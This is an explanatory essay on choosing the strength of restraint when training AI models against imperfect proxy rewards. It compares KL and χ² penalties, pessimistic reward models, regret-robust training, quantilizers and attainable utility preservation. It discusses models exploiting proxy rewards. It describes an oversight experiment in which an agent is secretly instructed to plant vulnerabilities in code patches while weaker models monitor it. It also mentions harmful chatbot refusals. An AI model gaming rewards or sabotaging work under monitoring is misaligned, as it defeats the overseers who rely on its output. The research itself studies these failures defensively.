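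Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts. With β at 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%. When they cut β tenfold to 0.005 and trained for four passes, χPO's win rate fell to 51.6% and DPO's fell to 0.5%. χPO was therefore much less harmed by a poor choice of settings. They call the evaluation preliminary and say it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

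### Using the proxy's correlation with the truth

A second χ² method comes with a formula for the strength. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the reference model. Elsewhere the proxy may be wrong by any amount. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove that

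true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

If r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1 at a χ² of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain takes a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement in the true reward. The matching objective is the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A developer could estimate r by having experts judge a sample of the reference model's answers, which is easier than finding every exploit in advance. But the theorem does not guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists.

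Here χ² measures changes in the situations an agent reaches as well as in its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The true reward, in thousands, was −73 for the base policy and −599 after training on the proxy with no penalty. With the usual KL penalty on actions it got no better than −73, and with the χ² penalty it reached −48. Training directly on the true reward reached −43.

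The χ² version also did best in a language-model test, but only narrowly, scoring 16.94 against 16.81 for KL. For chatbots that answer a single prompt, the distinction between actions and situations disappears. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of λ values for each method and reported the best, judged by the true reward, which a developer would not have.

### A reward model that doubts itself

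Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, leave the policy free and make the reward model cautious. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and repeatedly picks the answer it rates highest out of 64. It then lowers the scores of these winners relative to the reference model's answers, unless doing so would contradict the human comparisons. The reward model minimises

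( average score of the winners − average score of reference answers ) + c · ( error in predicting the human comparisons )

A small c makes the reward model more pessimistic, and a large c keeps it closer to the data. If the true reward is bounded and the network can represent it, the resulting best-of-n policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover well. The gap shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

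The test again used Reddit summaries, with a model of 1 billion parameters. A larger model judged how often its summaries beat human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimism removed the need for a KL penalty, and the last row shows that a model can drift a long way and still perform well. However, the pessimistic method beat the ordinary method with a penalty by only 0.6 points. The gain was larger on film reviews, where the model produced the intended positive continuations 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary method. The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, also reports that PET largely removed the reward model's bias towards long answers.

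The developer still has to choose c and the number of answers per round. Xu and colleagues took c from earlier work and chose 64 answers because their computing power was limited. Their theorem gives a formula for c, but the formula and the guarantee both contain the factor (1 + exp(R))², where rewards run from −R to R. At R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. The guarantee for χPO contains a similar exponential. Both theorems show how fast the error shrinks with more data, but they are too loose to use for setting values in a real run.

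### Training against the worst regret

Pessimism of this kind can go too far, for the same reason that minimising the worst loss can favour an overly strict setting. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to the reward model's errors instead. They assume that, for each prompt, the true scores differ from the proxy's by at most δ points in total, and they look for the policy π that minimises

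max over plausible rewards r of ( best average reward possible under r − average reward of π under r )

If the proxy scores two answers at 3 and 2, with δ = 4, a policy that always gives the first has a worst regret of 3, because the second might really be worth 6. The policy with the smallest worst regret, 1.875, gives the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. This is the same kind of hedge as mixing the middle and strict settings. A policy that maximised the worst-case reward would split its answers evenly and so ignore the proxy's ranking.

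If the proxy ranks every answer correctly and only its scores are wrong, the regret method is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst-case method. This guarantee covers badly scaled scores but not exploits, which are errors in ranking. A more general bound limits regret to an amount proportional to the size of the reward errors, provided the true reward lies within the assumed range.

In the experiment, a model of 0.5 billion parameters trained against a small reward model as the proxy, and a larger reward model measured the true reward. The largest improvement at any point in training was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for plain GRPO and 0.79 for the worst-case method. None of these runs had a KL penalty, but reporting the peak is equivalent to stopping each run at its best point, which should work about as well as a good penalty, based on Gao and colleagues' finding. When the proxy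 agreed with the larger reward model on 95.2% of comparisons instead of 85.7%, the methods' results were much closer together.

δ is as much a guess about the reward model as β was. Wang and colleagues let it grow with the KL drift, at a rate they had to choose along with a temperature. They searched over both, and their recipe for tuning relies on a stronger reward model. A simpler version with a fixed δ and a different way of assigning the correction is among those they found weaker.

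### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from a 2016 workshop paper, comes closest to a setting that works whatever the error is. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2015 announcement, *New paper*, motivates the design with the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base policy by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy takes them, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action.

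No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If every action a has a hidden harm c(a) that is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a)

The sum on the right is the base policy's expected harm. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with q = 10% causes one at most once in 100,000, even if the score rewards disasters. *Explained simply quantilizers* stresses the converse theorem, that no other method has a better guarantee if all we know about the harm is its expected value under the base policy. It also mentions that best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. Best-of-10 makes any answer at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy.

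On the two questions from the χPO example, setting q = 10% would limit the exploit to 10% of answers to its question, and the model would always give the real improvement on the other. At q = 1%, the model would always give the exploit on its question. So q still has to suit the conditions, but choosing it only requires knowing how much harm the base policy does and how much harm is tolerable. Both depend on the deployment, since a base policy that is harmless among ordinary users may do far more harm among attackers.

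The bound also weakens over long tasks. If an agent makes five decisions in a row with q = 10%, a harm that needs all five to go wrong can become 100,000 times as likely. Treating the whole task as one action avoids this, but then the base policy has to produce complete attempts at the task that are worth choosing from. A writer for the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem in a comment thread there.

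### Starting strict and relaxing

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalises side effects without requiring a list of them. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each one, Q(a) is the most the agent could still achieve on that goal after action a, and a₀ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

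reward(a) − λ · Σ |Q(a) − Q(a₀)| / scale

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) heavily penalizes actions that greatly increase or decrease what the agent could do next. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AUP agents in simple environments earned their reward and avoided side effects even when the auxiliary goals were random. The paper treats specifying a reward as a repeated game in which the designer corrects the reward after seeing what the agent does, but correction doesn't help if the agent has already made the right outcome impossible.

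This suggests choosing λ by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. Suppose a robot can tidy a desk quickly for a reward of 5, but will break a mug and incur a scaled penalty of 0.2. Tidying slowly earns 3 with a penalty of 0.02. Above λ = 150 the robot does nothing. Between 150 and about 11 it tidies slowly, and below that it tidies quickly and breaks the mug. A designer who lowers λ gradually reaches the safe behaviour first, because the first action to appear is the one with the most reward per unit of penalty. If no slow method exists, the first action to appear is tidying quickly, and the robot breaks the mug once λ falls below 25.

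Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, automate the adjustment. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker AI overseers and update λ after every decision:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss runs from 0 for a harmless action to 1, and α is the tolerated average. It is the same kind of rule as Gibbs and Candès's for alarm thresholds. If λ̄ is the level at which the agent always takes the safe default, the average loss over T decisions is at most

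α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T

where λ₀ is the starting value. With λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, starting at zero allows up to 11 percentage points of excess loss over the first 100 decisions. Starting at 3 allows only one.

The method was tested on 300 software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, was called ten times to score each patch.

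| Rule | Vulnerable patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No restraint | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but at 5% it recovered only a small part of the lost usefulness. The controller also received immediate feedback on whether each accepted patch was vulnerable, which a real software team may not discover for months.

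### When a strict start is sound

Suppose the losses in the first table are monthly. If the developer learns the true conditions after one month and then switches to the best setting, the year's total loss is at most 19 above the ideal after a strict start and up to 90 above it after a loose start. If the developer learns nothing all year, staying strict in benign conditions leads to a loss 228 above the ideal. The value of starting strict therefore depends on how good the evidence for relaxing later will be.

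That evidence has to include errors from a loose setting as well as a strict one. Overman and Bayati's rule lowers λ a little after every harmless action, so it finds the limit only after crossing it. That is acceptable when the result is a flawed patch that someone can fix, but not when it is a catastrophe, and they say the method is poorly suited to very rare disasters. A refusal threshold has a similar problem. The developer can read blocked requests and see how many were harmless, but nobody sees how much damage answering them would have done.

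Changes also have to be easy to reverse, which is true for an alarm threshold but not for a model whose weights are public. When β sets the strength of a penalty, a developer can train with a strong penalty first and continue with a weaker one, but again needs a trusted judge to choose the stage at which to stop.

Finally, the strict setting must do little harm itself. AUP assumes that doing nothing is safe, and Overman and Bayati assume that the default action has zero loss. But a chatbot's refusal can do harm, as biologists found with Fable 5. The audit sampling rate suits a strict start best, because a high rate produces the evidence the operator needs to lower it. However, someone who intends harm can wait until the rate falls.

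### Why no fixed strength suits every error

For any reference model and proxy reward, every strength of restraint does badly under some condition. If training changes the model at all, it makes some answers more common, and those may be the bad ones. The trained model would then be worse than the reference, and a stronger restraint would have been better. If the restraint is so strong that training changes nothing, the proxy may be exactly right, and the developer would have given up the whole gain. The developer cannot tell from the proxy scores or the training run which of these is true. *When to use quantilization* states the general problem: "an adversarial reward could thwart any strategy".

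Each method avoids this result by assuming something about the errors. Laidlaw and colleagues assume a correlation, and Wang and colleagues assume a maximum size. χPO and PET assume that their networks can represent the true reward and that their data cover the good answers. Quantilizers need the hidden part of the reward to contain only harms and the base policy to do little harm. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption about the base policy by arguing that a teacher may forget some possible failures but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. This defence is weaker for a language model whose base policy comes from millions of other people's texts.

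The argument covers every conceivable error, but real reward models make only some of them. One strength might therefore do well across all the errors that occur in, say, summarising or coding, though only trusted judgements on many such tasks could show whether it does. The argument also doesn't imply that all penalties are equally good, since a badly chosen β harmed χPO far less than DPO. So far this has had little effect on practice. Lambert reports that KL divergence from a reference model is still the most popular restraint in 2026, and that many alternatives appear in one generation of models and disappear by the next.
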